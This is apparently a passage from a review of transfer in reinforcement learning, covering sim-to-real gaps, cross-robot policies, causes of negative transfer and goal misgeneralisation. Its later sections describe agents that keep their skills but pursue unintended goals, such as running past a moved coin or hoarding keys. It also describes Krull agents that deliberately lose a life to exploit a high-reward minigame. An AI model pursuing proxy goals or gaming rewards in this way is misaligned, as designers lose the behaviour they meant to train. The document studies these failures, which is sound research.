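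A gap of more than 56 points on new tasks is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused it, because the two models also differ in size, earlier training and use of written reasoning. Training the same Qwen model on demonstrations would be a fairer test. Tang and colleagues also took π0.5's LIBERO score from the model's developers and its LIBERO-Pro scores from the researchers who created that benchmark, rather than running the model themselves.

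Both models did worse when what the robot sees changed. On LIBERO-Plus, which mainly varies conditions such as the camera and lighting, π0.5 lost 11.2 points and the reasoning model lost 12.2. The reasoning model's largest loss, 36.5 points, came when the arm started in a different position.

Vision-language-action models can transfer some skills to a new robot. *π0.7* (2026) reports that its model folded shirts with a robot even though its training data had no examples of that robot doing the task, and that it did as well as people who operated the robot remotely without having practised on it.

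### The same command on different arms

Even with an interface based on hand positions, a heavy arm and a light one can respond differently to the same command because they speed up and slow down differently. In *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained one policy to copy experts on ten simulated tasks with five arms weighing 4.5 to 33.5 kilograms, then tested it on four other arms.

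A standard policy succeeded in about 82 per cent of attempts, whether or not it had trained on the arm. The arm's weight mattered more. The policy succeeded about 85 per cent of the time with an unfamiliar 3.6-kilogram arm, but only 74 per cent with the heaviest arm, which it had trained on. On an unfamiliar heavy KUKA arm, the policy did worse after training on three arms than after training on one. Liu and colleagues think it averaged the movements that suited different arms and produced one that suited none of them.

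Their own method also trains the policy's network to predict the result of each action, so the network has to represent how the current arm responds. This raised the success rate on both heavy arms to about 89 per cent. The simulator pulls the gripper towards its target without modelling the motors in detail, so the size of the effect may differ on real arms. Tang and colleagues' controller probably avoids much of the problem with heavy arms by waiting for the arm to reach its target before the model chooses the next move.

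Transfer is harder if the policy controls the joints directly. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, Spraggett (2025) trained a policy to make humanoid robots stand up after a fall, using seven simulated robots between 0.48 and 0.81 metres tall. The policy adjusted the joints that all seven had in common and received no input identifying the robot. Spraggett trained it on six robots and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each robot in turn. It succeeded 72 per cent of the time on a robot called Wolfgang, but only 17 to 42 per cent of the time on the others.

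The choice of training robots mattered more than their number. The success rate on the Wolfgang robot rose from 37 per cent with one training robot to 86 per cent with four, then fell slightly with six. Training on three very different robots, with none in between, gave a success rate of at most 16 per cent. Shared training also taught another robot, NUGUS, a skill it could hardly learn alone, with a success rate 61 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained only on NUGUS.

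The quality of the data matters too. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), four-legged robots benefited from recordings of many different robots, but two humanoids did much worse with these recordings than with their own data alone. This happened only when the recordings contained a lot of poor behaviour.

### Contact, sensing and timing

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that are easy to confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The performance gap is the difference between a policy's scores in the two:

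performance gap = |*J*(simulation) − *J*(reality)|

A policy can do well in reality despite an inaccurate simulator if it doesn't depend on the details the simulator gets wrong. A small gap between simulated and real performance can be misleading, like a small generalisation gap. Tang and colleagues' final model averaged 75 per cent success on the two tasks in simulation and 60 per cent on the real robot, a gap of 15 points. The base model's gap was smaller, about 12 points, because it averaged 12 per cent in simulation and never succeeded in reality.

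Physical contact is a common cause of failure when a skill moves from simulation to a real robot. Simulators usually treat objects as rigid and simplify friction, so a grip that holds in simulation may slip in reality. Liu and colleagues tested their policy on a real KUKA arm without further training, and it succeeded in 95 of 120 trials (79 per cent). It reached a target position in 90 per cent of trials but opened a window in only 65 per cent and a drawer in 70 per cent. The gripper often pushed against the side of the window handle, a method that had worked in simulation. The real drawer tilted downwards as it opened, so the arm followed it down, hit the table and triggered a safety stop.

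Touch sensors can help a robot cope with contact. In *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a team at ByteDance Seed trained a five-fingered hand in simulation to turn a cube 90 degrees at a time. On the real hand, the policy averaged 25.1 consecutive turns with full touch sensing, 7.5 with only the location of contact and 1.1 without touch. Each average comes from ten trials, and the results with full sensing ranged from 8 to 55 turns. The team didn't report the same comparison in simulation, so some of the difference may reflect how hard it is to turn a cube without touch.

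A sensor helps only if its simulated readings resemble the real ones. *Beyond Binary* (2026) left out sideways forces on the fingertips because the simulator estimated them unreliably. The real touch sensors also reported contact late, which matters in fast tasks, so the training simulation included the measured delay.

Timing can also fail elsewhere in the system. Real motors lag behind their commands, messages arrive late, and a controller may run at a different rate from the simulated one. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that this can make movement jerky or unstable. Tang and colleagues' system largely avoids these problems because the arm comes to rest before the model sees the next image. However, the model reasons for about 4.3 seconds on average before each move, even on a very fast processor. That delay is acceptable for handling blocks on a table, but too long for catching a falling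 cup.

Some researchers use simulation only for the part of a skill that it models well. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025), a robot hand learned the basic finger movements for screwdriving and fastening nuts on simplified simulated objects. A person then used those movements to guide the real robot and collect examples with touch data, from which a second policy learned. This second policy made more progress on both tasks than a policy transferred directly from simulation, and it also worked with unfamiliar nuts and screwdrivers.

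## When do learned skills make an agent worse at a new task?

Extra training can make an agent worse at a new task. For example, a policy that had practised with three robot arms moved an unfamiliar heavy arm less well than one that had practised with a single arm. This kind of harm has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Negative transfer means doing worse than an agent trained from scratch, so an agent that gets worse while training on a new task but still matches a from-scratch learner has only lost the benefit of its earlier training.

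### Actions that now do the opposite

If Taylor and Stone's hill-climbing car faces the opposite direction, "Forward" drives it the wrong way. In *Cross-Domain Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Target Apprentice*, Joshi and Chowdhary (2018) made a similar change to a simulated pendulum. The agent can push left, push right or do nothing. Its motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so it has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top. The target task used the same pendulum, but the researchers flipped the sign of the control, so every push went the opposite way.

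An agent that started from the old policy never balanced the pendulum. It settled at a much lower average reward than an agent trained from scratch, and it used more samples. The from-scratch agent was unaffected because it had not already learned which way a push would go. Joshi and Chowdhary plot these results but don't state the size of the gap. Starting from the old policy had helped in another of their experiments, where wind blew through part of a grid world. That agent reached the best average reward in about 120,000 steps, compared with 170,000 from scratch.

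Their remedy keeps the old policy but corrects its actions. The agent first acts at random in the target task and uses the results to learn an approximate model of how that task responds. It then repeats these steps:

1. Let the old policy choose an action, and predict the state that would follow in the source task.
2. Use the new model to predict the state that would follow in the target task.
3. Subtract the second prediction from the first, divide by the estimated effect of one unit of action, and add the result to the action.

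Suppose an action of +1 raises the state by 1 in the source task and lowers it by 1 in the target task. The old policy chooses +1. The predicted changes in state differ by 1 − (−1) = 2, and each unit of action changes the target state by −1, so the correction is 2 / (−1) = −2 and the corrected action is 1 − 2 = −1. This action raises the state by 1 in the target task, just as the old policy's action does in the source task.

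With this correction, the flipped sign made no difference to performance. But the proof behind the method assumes that an action's effect is proportional to its size, and a real motor may be too weak to supply the correction. The method also reproduces the old movements, so it can't help if the new task needs different ones.

Habits can be as unsuitable as movements, which may be why a language model did worse in an online shop after training in BabyAI.

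### Skills that run past the goal

Adding a skill to an agent's choices can make it worse at a new task even if it can still take single steps, as the example of a short corridor shows.

Suppose a robot starts at the left end of a corridor with eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, and has to stop in cell 3. It doesn't know where the goal is, so it chooses its actions at random. If it can only step left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is, it needs 12 choices on average.

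Suppose the robot also has a third action, a skill that runs ten cells to the right or until it meets the wall. Running through cell 3 doesn't count as stopping there, so every use of the skill leaves the robot in cell 10, seven steps from the goal. The robot has one chance in 13 of reaching the goal before it first uses the skill. From cell 10, it has one chance in 610 of getting back to the goal before it uses the skill again. The average number of choices needed to reach the goal rises from 12 to about 1,690.

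If the goal were in cell 10, the same skill would reduce the number of choices the robot needs from 110 to about three.

McGovern, Sutton and Fagg (1997), in *Roles of Macro-Actions in Accelerating Reinforcement Learning*, tested macro-actions, an early form of option, that each carried an agent across an empty grid world in one direction until it met a wall. The agent learned faster with macro-actions than without them when the goal was in the top row, but more slowly when the goal was in the centre. In a test without a goal, an agent that chose at random among single steps and macro-actions spent most of its time along the edges.

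Macro-actions also affect how quickly an agent learns from a reward it has found. Ordinary Q-learning passes information about the reward back one step at a time, while a macro-action can pass it back over many steps at once. To isolate this effect, McGovern and colleagues had both methods learn from the same random walk, with the goal in a favourable place. After three visits to the goal, the method with macro-actions had learned a route from the start, while Q-learning had non-zero values for only three states. The researchers judged this effect larger than the effect on exploration. A follow-up paper, *Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, found both effects significant in grid worlds and simulated robot environments. A skill can therefore slow the search for a reward and still speed up learning afterwards.

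Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that even perfect skills can do harm. Their agent had to cross a grid of four rooms to a goal near the far corner. It had four options, each of which took the best route to one of the doorways. Every doorway was at least five steps from the goal, so an agent that had almost reached the goal could choose an option at random and lose all its progress. They compared four agents, averaging 50 runs of each:

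| Agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Single steps only | Learned at a moderate pace |
| Options available everywhere from the start | Learned most slowly |
| Options added after 20 episodes | Matched the single-step agent at first, then improved rapidly |
| Options available from the start, except in the goal's room | Learned quickly |

Delaying the options avoids the harm but gives up any early benefit. Limiting where they can start works from the first episode, but someone has to know roughly where the goal is.

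Another possible remedy is to start with high value estimates for every action, so that the agent tries each one until experience lowers its estimate. In Jong and colleagues' experiments, this removed both the harm and the benefit of options. Even an agent with an option that led straight to the goal learned no faster than one without options, because it still had to try all the alternatives.

Jong and colleagues also cast doubt on some earlier evidence for options. Researchers often trained new options by replaying stored experience, then compared the agent with one that had neither options nor replay. When they gave the same amount of replay to an agent that had only single-step actions, it improved just as much as the agent with options.

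Hierarchical agents can avoid the overshooting problem if their skills can stop in more places than a few doorways, as they can in Manenti and Iannelli's grid world. There, earlier training on one goal sped up learning of another and made the agent's rewards vary less, though the researchers had considered whether it might bias the agent against the new goal.

### Starting points that slow learning

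Transferred weights can also be a bad starting point for learning a new task. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) tested this with Atari games in *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one network to copy the action choices of expert networks in 13 games, replaced its output layer, and used the remaining weights to start a DQN agent on a new game. They compared this agent with an otherwise identical one that started from random weights.

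These are scores on three of the seven target games:

| Game and starting weights | 1 million frames | 5 million | 10 million | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, random | 1.2 | 202.8 | 258.7 | 152.0 |
| Breakout, pretrained | 18.4 | 308.6 | 311.3 | 239.9 |
| Robotank, random | 4.8 | 21.1 | 34.0 | 21.1 |
| Robotank, pretrained | 3.5 | 16.9 | 23.0 | 14.8 |
| Krull, random | 4,302 | 6,754 | 6,005 | 5,903 |
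| Krull, pretrained | 5,827 | 7,277 | 7,835 | 7,227 |

In experiments by Parisotto and colleagues, pretraining raised the average Breakout score by 58 per cent and lowered the average Robotank score by 30 per cent. One of the source games was Pong, in which the player also hits a ball with a paddle, and a network that can already find the ball has an advantage in Breakout. Robotank was the only game with a first-person 3D view, so the pretrained features may have been little use there. Parisotto and colleagues say only that pretraining seems to slow learning in Robotank. That caution is sensible, because each score averages several test periods and doesn't show how much scores would vary between separate training runs.

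In Krull, by contrast, there was no sign that transfer did harm. Every agent, whatever its starting weights, learned to lose its life deliberately in the first minigame to reach another, set in a spider's web, where jumping almost at random earned a very high reward. The pretrained agent scored somewhat higher, but the researchers concluded that transfer didn't really help, because no agent got past this trick.

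Parisotto and colleagues also found that training too long on the source games hurt transfer, probably because the network became too specialised, so they stopped after 4 million frames per game.

*Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) found a milder slowdown in a simulated robot arm that learned to reach a position and then to pick up and place an object among obstacles. The arm took about 1.5 to 1.6 million steps to succeed in 70 per cent of attempts, while one trained from scratch took about 1.3 million. The final success rates were 76 to 78 per cent with transfer and about 80 per cent without, a difference small enough to be chance with three runs. But in the same study, an arm that had learned to reach and then to push achieved a high success rate at sliding an object sooner than one trained from scratch.

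Whether a source task helps or hurts can depend on the learning algorithm. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained agents on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong for 10 million steps and then moved them to one of the other games. During the first 20 million steps on the new game, earlier training mostly helped DQN, which learns action values. PPO, which adjusts its policy directly, mostly gained nothing or did worse than when trained from scratch.

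Halvagal and colleagues link this to how the networks group situations. In a maze, DQN represented situations similarly if they were equivalent under a homomorphism, such as two positions on matching branches. PPO grouped situations that called for the same action. Symmetry can carry over between games, but the right action in a given picture usually doesn't. DQN's one clear failure fits this account, since it occurred when agents moved from Space Invaders, where the left and right sides mirror each other, to Pong, where the top mirrors the bottom. Still, the experiment covers three games with three seeds each and shows only a correlation. The researchers haven't yet tested whether training PPO to represent symmetry improves its transfer.

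One remedy is to choose a better source. Parisotto and colleagues suggested this in 2015, and *FAST* (2025) does it for simulated driving. It compares a description of the new task with descriptions of earlier ones and starts from the policy of the most similar task. On three target tasks, it performed competitively with a tuned baseline trained from scratch, in far fewer training steps. But a similarity measure can help only if it includes what matters for the policy. The two pendulums, for example, would be a perfect match under a measure based on appearance, because they look identical.

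### A network that stops learning

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. A network can lose plasticity even while training on a single task. One likely reason is that an agent learns its value estimates partly from its own later estimates. These keep changing, so the network repeatedly adapts to targets that soon become outdated.

Researchers look for lost plasticity with several indicators:

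- Dormant neurons are units that hardly respond to any input.
- Feature rank is the number of independent ways in which the network's internal descriptions of situations differ. If it describes three situations as (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), all three lie on one line and the rank is 1. An output layer that weighs and adds these numbers always gives the second situation twice the value of the first, even if it should be worth less.
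- Weight change measures how much the weights still move during training.
- Curvature rank is the number of directions in which the training error curves noticeably. A nearly flat error surface gives training little guidance.

In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) found a failure that these indicators didn't explain. They tested two algorithms on robot-arm tasks from Meta-World: PPO, and SAC, which stores and reuses past experience. Both learned to push an object around a wall within 3 million steps when they started from scratch. But after training on a task called sweep-into, both completely failed to learn the wall task in the same number of steps. The researchers let every weight change, so no safeguard for old skills was restricting what the network could learn.

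Many neurons were dormant and the feature rank was low, which suggested lost plasticity, but the other two indicators suggested the opposite. Four methods for preserving plasticity, each aimed at a different indicator, left success on the wall task far below that of an agent trained from scratch.

To see how common such failures were, Ahn and colleagues selected 24 tasks that both PPO and SAC could learn from scratch and sorted them into eight groups by name. They then ran 780 experiments in which an agent trained on two tasks in a row, covering 39 pairs of groups, both algorithms and ten seeds. Training on the first task generally hurt learning of the second more with PPO than with SAC. With SAC, the harm was small when a Plate task came either first or second, and large when a Sweep task did.

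Their remedy, Reset & Distill, uses two networks:

1. Give the learner random weights and train it on the new task in the usual way.
2. Run the trained learner and record the situations it meets, with its action probabilities in each.
3. Train the second network to reproduce these probabilities, along with a small stored sample from every earlier task.
4. Wipe the learner's weights and start on the next task.

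The learner inherits nothing that could interfere with its learning. The second network keeps the skills without having to discover them by trial and error, and it learns from fixed targets instead of value estimates that keep changing.

Ahn and colleagues tested this on three long sequences of tasks, one chosen for low negative transfer ("easy"), one for high negative transfer ("hard") and one at random. The table shows the average success rate right after learning each task, minus the rate from scratch, in percentage points:

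| Method | Easy | Hard | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fine-tuning | −9.6 | −50.0 | −19.3 |
| SAC, Reset & Distill | −0.2 | −4.1 | −1.4 |
| PPO, fine-tuning | −37.9 | −62.4 | −42.5 |
| PPO, Reset & Distill | +2.5 | +2.5 | +1.3 |

Resetting almost eliminates the harm from earlier skills, but it also removes their benefit, because the learner starts every task from nothing. The best transfer score it can be expected to achieve is therefore close to zero. The method produces one network with many skills, but each skill still takes as much training as it would if learned separately.

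Lost plasticity may also explain a result in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (November 2026), which suggests this cause but leaves the question open. The paper tested whether pretraining a critic, a network that estimates values, on 64 robot tasks would help it learn new ones faster. The pretrained critic gave a much higher success rate at first, so a test that stopped after the first round of training would have shown positive transfer. But a critic with random starting weights caught up after that round and then overtook it, both in new scenes and with new objects.

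### Skills that fade before the agent needs them

Suppose a robot can carry a plate to the table but can't open the cupboard where the plates are. An engineer fine-tunes it on the whole task. At first, every attempt ends at the closed door, so the robot gets no practice at carrying. Each update that helps it open the door also changes weights it uses for carrying. By the time the robot can open the door, it may no longer be able to carry a plate.

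*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can lose a learned skill during fine-tuning. A robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall in one episode. It had already learned the last two stages, but after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success rate on the wall stage had fallen to zero, even though the policy still gave a high probability to some of the right actions. The arm later relearned the stage slowly and in a different way. Over the whole task, fine-tuning performed practically the same as training from scratch.

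The arm did no worse than the from-scratch baseline, so this isn't negative transfer by the strict definition. But the arm did lose a useful advantage. When the researchers made it rehearse its old skills during fine-tuning, it completed all four stages in 80 per cent of attempts.

The same forgetting occurred in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with a series of dangerous rooms. The agent had learned to play from Room 7 onwards, then trained on the whole game. It took about 20 million steps to reach Room 7 again, and by then its success rate there had dropped considerably. The success rate never fully recovered. When the agent rehearsed the old skill during training, the skill stayed stable.

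An agent can lose a skill during fine-tuning even if it starts out competent at every stage. In NetHack, a game set in a dungeon with many levels, Wołczyk and colleagues started from a network trained to copy 115 billion moves by a rule-based program. It scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, so fine-tuning gave it little practice at the later ones. Its score fell and didn't recover. When they used a method that kept the policy close to the original, the score rose to about 10,000.

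The right safeguard depends on why the agent isn't getting practice. Wołczyk and colleagues compared two safeguards that penalise differences between the old and new policies' action probabilities. Behavioural cloning applies the penalty in situations stored from the earlier training, while kickstarting applies it in the situations the agent is meeting now. Kickstarting worked best in NetHack, where the original policy was decent from the start. It failed completely with the robot arm and in Montezuma's Revenge, because it made the agent copy the old policy in early stages that the old policy had never learned.

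All such safeguards against forgetting stop the agent from improving on its old policy when that policy is poor. Some old behaviour may be worth forgetting, but nobody has a general way to tell which. In NetHack, for example, fine-tuning discards the skill of solving a box-pushing puzzle because it brings no immediate reward, but solving the puzzle unlocks equipment that is crucial later.

An agent can also lose a skill while still using it. In *ADEPT* (2026), a pretrained policy for dexterous manipulation did well on a new task before any further training. Ordinary fine-tuning with PPO then cut its success at repositioning objects to zero within a few updates. Lack of practice can't explain such a rapid loss. The paper attributes it to several mismatches with pretraining, including a new reward and extra observations. The humanoid policies that Sikchi and colleagues fine-tuned broke down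 just as quickly.

*ADEPT*'s remedy has three steps. A new policy that accepts the extra observations first learns to copy the old one. The critic then learns to estimate values for the new task, so that its early mistakes don't affect the policy. Finally, training changes the policy in small steps, which preserves the basic reaching and grasping skills while the agent learns the new behaviour.

### Tasks that pull shared weights in different directions

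When an agent trains on several tasks at once, each task has its own gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the return on that task fastest. Interference occurs when these directions conflict.

Suppose two tasks share two weights, and their gradients are

*g*_A = (1, 0) and *g*_B = (−3, 1)

An update in the combined direction moves the weights by a small multiple of (−2, 1). The effect on each task is proportional to the dot product of its gradient with this direction:

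task A: 1 × (−2) + 0 × 1 = −2

task B: (−3) × (−2) + 1 × 1 = 7

The combined update improves task B but makes task A worse, although training on A alone would have improved it. The dot product of the two gradients is −3, and because it is negative, a small step along either task's gradient makes the other task worse. If the gradients had been the same length, the combined update would have improved both tasks, though more slowly than training on each alone, unless the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions.

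Harm in shared training doesn't prove that gradients conflict, as a study of two Atari games illustrates. Mittel, Munukutla and Yadav (2018), in *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on Pong and then on Breakout, using several copies of the agent that played in parallel and updated the same weights. Some copies played Breakout itself. The others played Pong through a program that made its pictures look like Breakout. The baseline was an agent trained only on Breakout, with no earlier training. The results depended on the mixture:

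| Copies playing Breakout : copies playing converted Pong | Total reward | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47,960 | 1.00 |
| 3 : 1 | 74,932 | 1.56 |
| 2 : 1 | 65,376 | 1.36 |
| 1 : 1 | 18,400 | 0.38 |
| 1 : 3 | 17,403 | 0.36 |

Training a few copies of the agent on converted pictures did no harm, but training half or more of them that way severely slowed early learning. All the mixtures eventually reached about the same performance. The copies trained on converted pictures may have moved the weights away from values that work for Breakout. But an agent trained only on converted pictures learned very little, so the poor mixtures may also have had too little useful experience. Mittel and colleagues didn't measure the gradients. Replacing the copies trained on converted pictures with idle ones would help to separate the two explanations.

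The cause is also unclear for the policy that Liu, Meng and colleagues trained on several robot arms. It learned by copying experts, which rules out poor exploration, but they didn't report conflicting gradients. Their remedy, training the network to predict the result of each action, may also reduce interference. Once a network can distinguish the tasks, it can respond differently to each, and their updates are less likely to conflict.

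### How to tell the causes apart

An engineer can run an unchanged copy of the old policy on the new task and compare it with a policy that acts at random. If the unchanged copy does worse than random from the first attempt, its actions are probably wrong for the task, as with the flipped pendulum. If it does something competent that earns no reward, the agent may still have its skills but be pursuing the wrong goal. If the unchanged copy does well and the copy in training gets worse, the training is damaging the skill.

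A score for the whole task may not show that damage if the agent rarely reaches the later stages. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore started their NetHack agents at the points where an expert had first entered particular levels, and averaged the results over 200 games each time.

Freezing the skills doesn't fix bad exploration. Jong and colleagues' doorway skills never changed during training and still hurt learning. Removing the skills, or blocking them in part of the environment, tests whether learning speeds up without them.

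If a learner **reset to random weights** succeeds under otherwise identical conditions, the inherited weights were the problem. The reset has to be complete. Ahn and colleagues gave a new learner random weights but also fed it features from a network that held the old skills. It still struggled with the wall task after sweep-into, and learned the task only when they removed that connection too.

If resetting a network helps it learn a new task, the network may have lost its plasticity, or its weights may have been a bad starting point for that task. Training the same network without the reset on some other easy tasks would help distinguish these explanations, because a network that has lost its plasticity should struggle with most of them.

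Whether earlier learning harms a new task can depend on the order of the tasks. In Ahn and colleagues' first experiment, the network that had failed on the wall task later learned to close a window with a much higher success rate. A permanent loss of plasticity can't easily explain that recovery. With SAC, tasks from the Push group did little harm when they came first but often suffered when they came second, so swapping two tasks can change how much one harms the other. Testing every order soon becomes impractical, since eight tasks have 40,320 possible orders. Testing only the 56 ordered pairs is more practical, but it can't reveal damage that builds up over a long sequence.

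Training order also helps to identify interference. If performance on two tasks is worse when one network learns both than when separate networks learn them, the shared weights are a likely cause. Measuring the dot product of the two tasks' gradients at many points in training would be a more direct test.

If replaying data from old situations restores performance on the new task, forgetting was at least part of the problem, as it was for the four-stage robot arm. In Ahn and colleagues' hard sequence, a method that replayed earlier tasks cut SAC's forgetting from 50.4 percentage points to 0.5, but its average shortfall on new tasks was 51.3 points, compared with 50.0 for plain fine-tuning. Forgetting therefore did not make those tasks hard to learn. With the flipped pendulum, replay would probably hurt performance, because the agent would keep rehearsing pushes that now go the wrong way.

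## Can a skill transfer while the goal does not?

During training in CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that seeks the coin earns the same reward as one that simply runs right. The reward therefore can't determine which of the two goals the agent learns, and the difference appears only when someone moves the coin. If the agent then dodges every obstacle but runs past the coin to the end of the level, its skill has transferred but the intended goal hasn't. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent in a new setting competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant the reward to teach.

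This can happen even if the reward is exactly right, as it is in CoinRun. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but call for very different behaviour elsewhere, an agent can perform perfectly in training and pursue the wrong goal afterwards. The proof shows that such an agent is possible but does not show that training is likely to produce it.

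### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of skills transferring without the intended goal. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels that always had the coin at the right end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

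The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident. When researchers repeated the experiment for *CoinRun* (2023), their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept going right.

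Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. If the total stayed at 100,000 levels, 2 per cent is 2,000 levels, and agents learned more about the intended goal from these than from the other 98,000.

An agent can learn a substitute goal even if it doesn't match the real one perfectly. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese. In other training runs, the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

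### Too many keys

In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless.

The agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though this only delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying. It had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, not just as a means to the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it gives more frequent feedback than opening chests.

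### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Goal misgeneralisation differs from simple incompetence in that the agent still acts skilfully in the new setting and its behaviour leads to some consistent end.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both kinds of failure with one agent. The agent earned rewards in a simulated world for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it didn't know at the start. During training, it learned to follow an expert that visited them correctly. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully despite the penalties, which is goal misgeneralisation. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill rather than goal misgeneralisation.

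Another attempt by the same team failed the test. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a team member recalls their guess that a language model that had been summarising news might invent facts when summarising essays with none. The model sometimes did, but its behaviour seemed strange rather than a competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues turn the test into a calculation that compares two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the agent is heading for some goal, and the path's probability is averaged over all possible goals. In the second, the agent is a "device" with a fixed response to whatever is in front of it. If the path is more probable under the goal explanation and the reward is low, they classify the failure as goal misgeneralisation. In a 20-by-20 grid, paths to the place where the goal used to be were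 about 8 million times as probable under the goal explanation as under the device explanation. Paths that mostly wandered at random were more probable under the device explanation.

The researchers generated these paths to imitate each kind of failure, so they haven't shown that the calculation works on trained agents. The calculation also soon becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the researchers never formally define a low reward. This matters because the 59 per cent success rate with the moved coin looks low only when compared with a baseline of 55 per cent.

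### Is it a goal or only a cue?

The CoinRun agent may have no goal at all, only a habit of pressing "right" and jumping over things. In a follow-up experiment, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test whether the agent was heading for it. The agent went straight through all 114 times it got there, so it wasn't seeking the wall, but either a habit or a goal of moving right would produce that result. The critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, so the critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin.

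The maze experiment is better evidence that the agent learned a goal. The route to the top right corner often leads away from it at first, so an agent that only pressed "up" and "right" would get stuck. The trained agent reached the corner by different routes in different mazes.

Shah and colleagues' definition avoids the dispute because it describes behaviour and doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively from either behaviour or a network's internal activity. Other researchers have proposed measures anyway, including one in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) that compares an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it fails for lack of skill, and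 one that does no better than chance scores 0.

The most useful evidence comes from situations where an agent pursuing a goal would behave differently from one following a cue. An agent with a goal should find another route when its usual one is blocked, and should choose consistently among objects it has never seen together. An agent that follows a cue should fail when the cue disappears.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents choose consistently between objects. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with one pair in each maze. For each agent, they used three-quarters of the pairs to score every object, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The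 predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time. Unrelated reflexes would be unlikely to produce choices that fit a single ranking so well, but a simple attraction to crosses could.

Researchers can also look inside the network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), they subtracted a "cheese vector" from the activity of a network that navigates mazes. This often changed the agent's moves in the same way as hiding the cheese. The network therefore contains information about the cheese that affects its choices, but this doesn't prove that it plans a route to the cheese. A decision-tree policy is easier to check. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the rules of one such policy showed that it had not learned to look for the goal, which was always in the same corner during training.

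Whether an agent is incompetent or pursuing the wrong goal matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that better predictions of the world help an incompetent agent, but can make matters worse when an agent uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents on one object and then on another. What the agents had learned to value in the first stage still affected their choices after the second, even when it was irrelevant to the new goal.

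Their model of this process treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4, every feature starts at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn:

| After training on | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Then black crosses | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, a black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape. Training has to add only 2 more, which it splits between "cross" and "black". The agent therefore still values red above black, even though the second stage used only black objects. The model predicts that the agent will choose a red ring over a black ring about 73 per cent of the time.

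The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages predicted them almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

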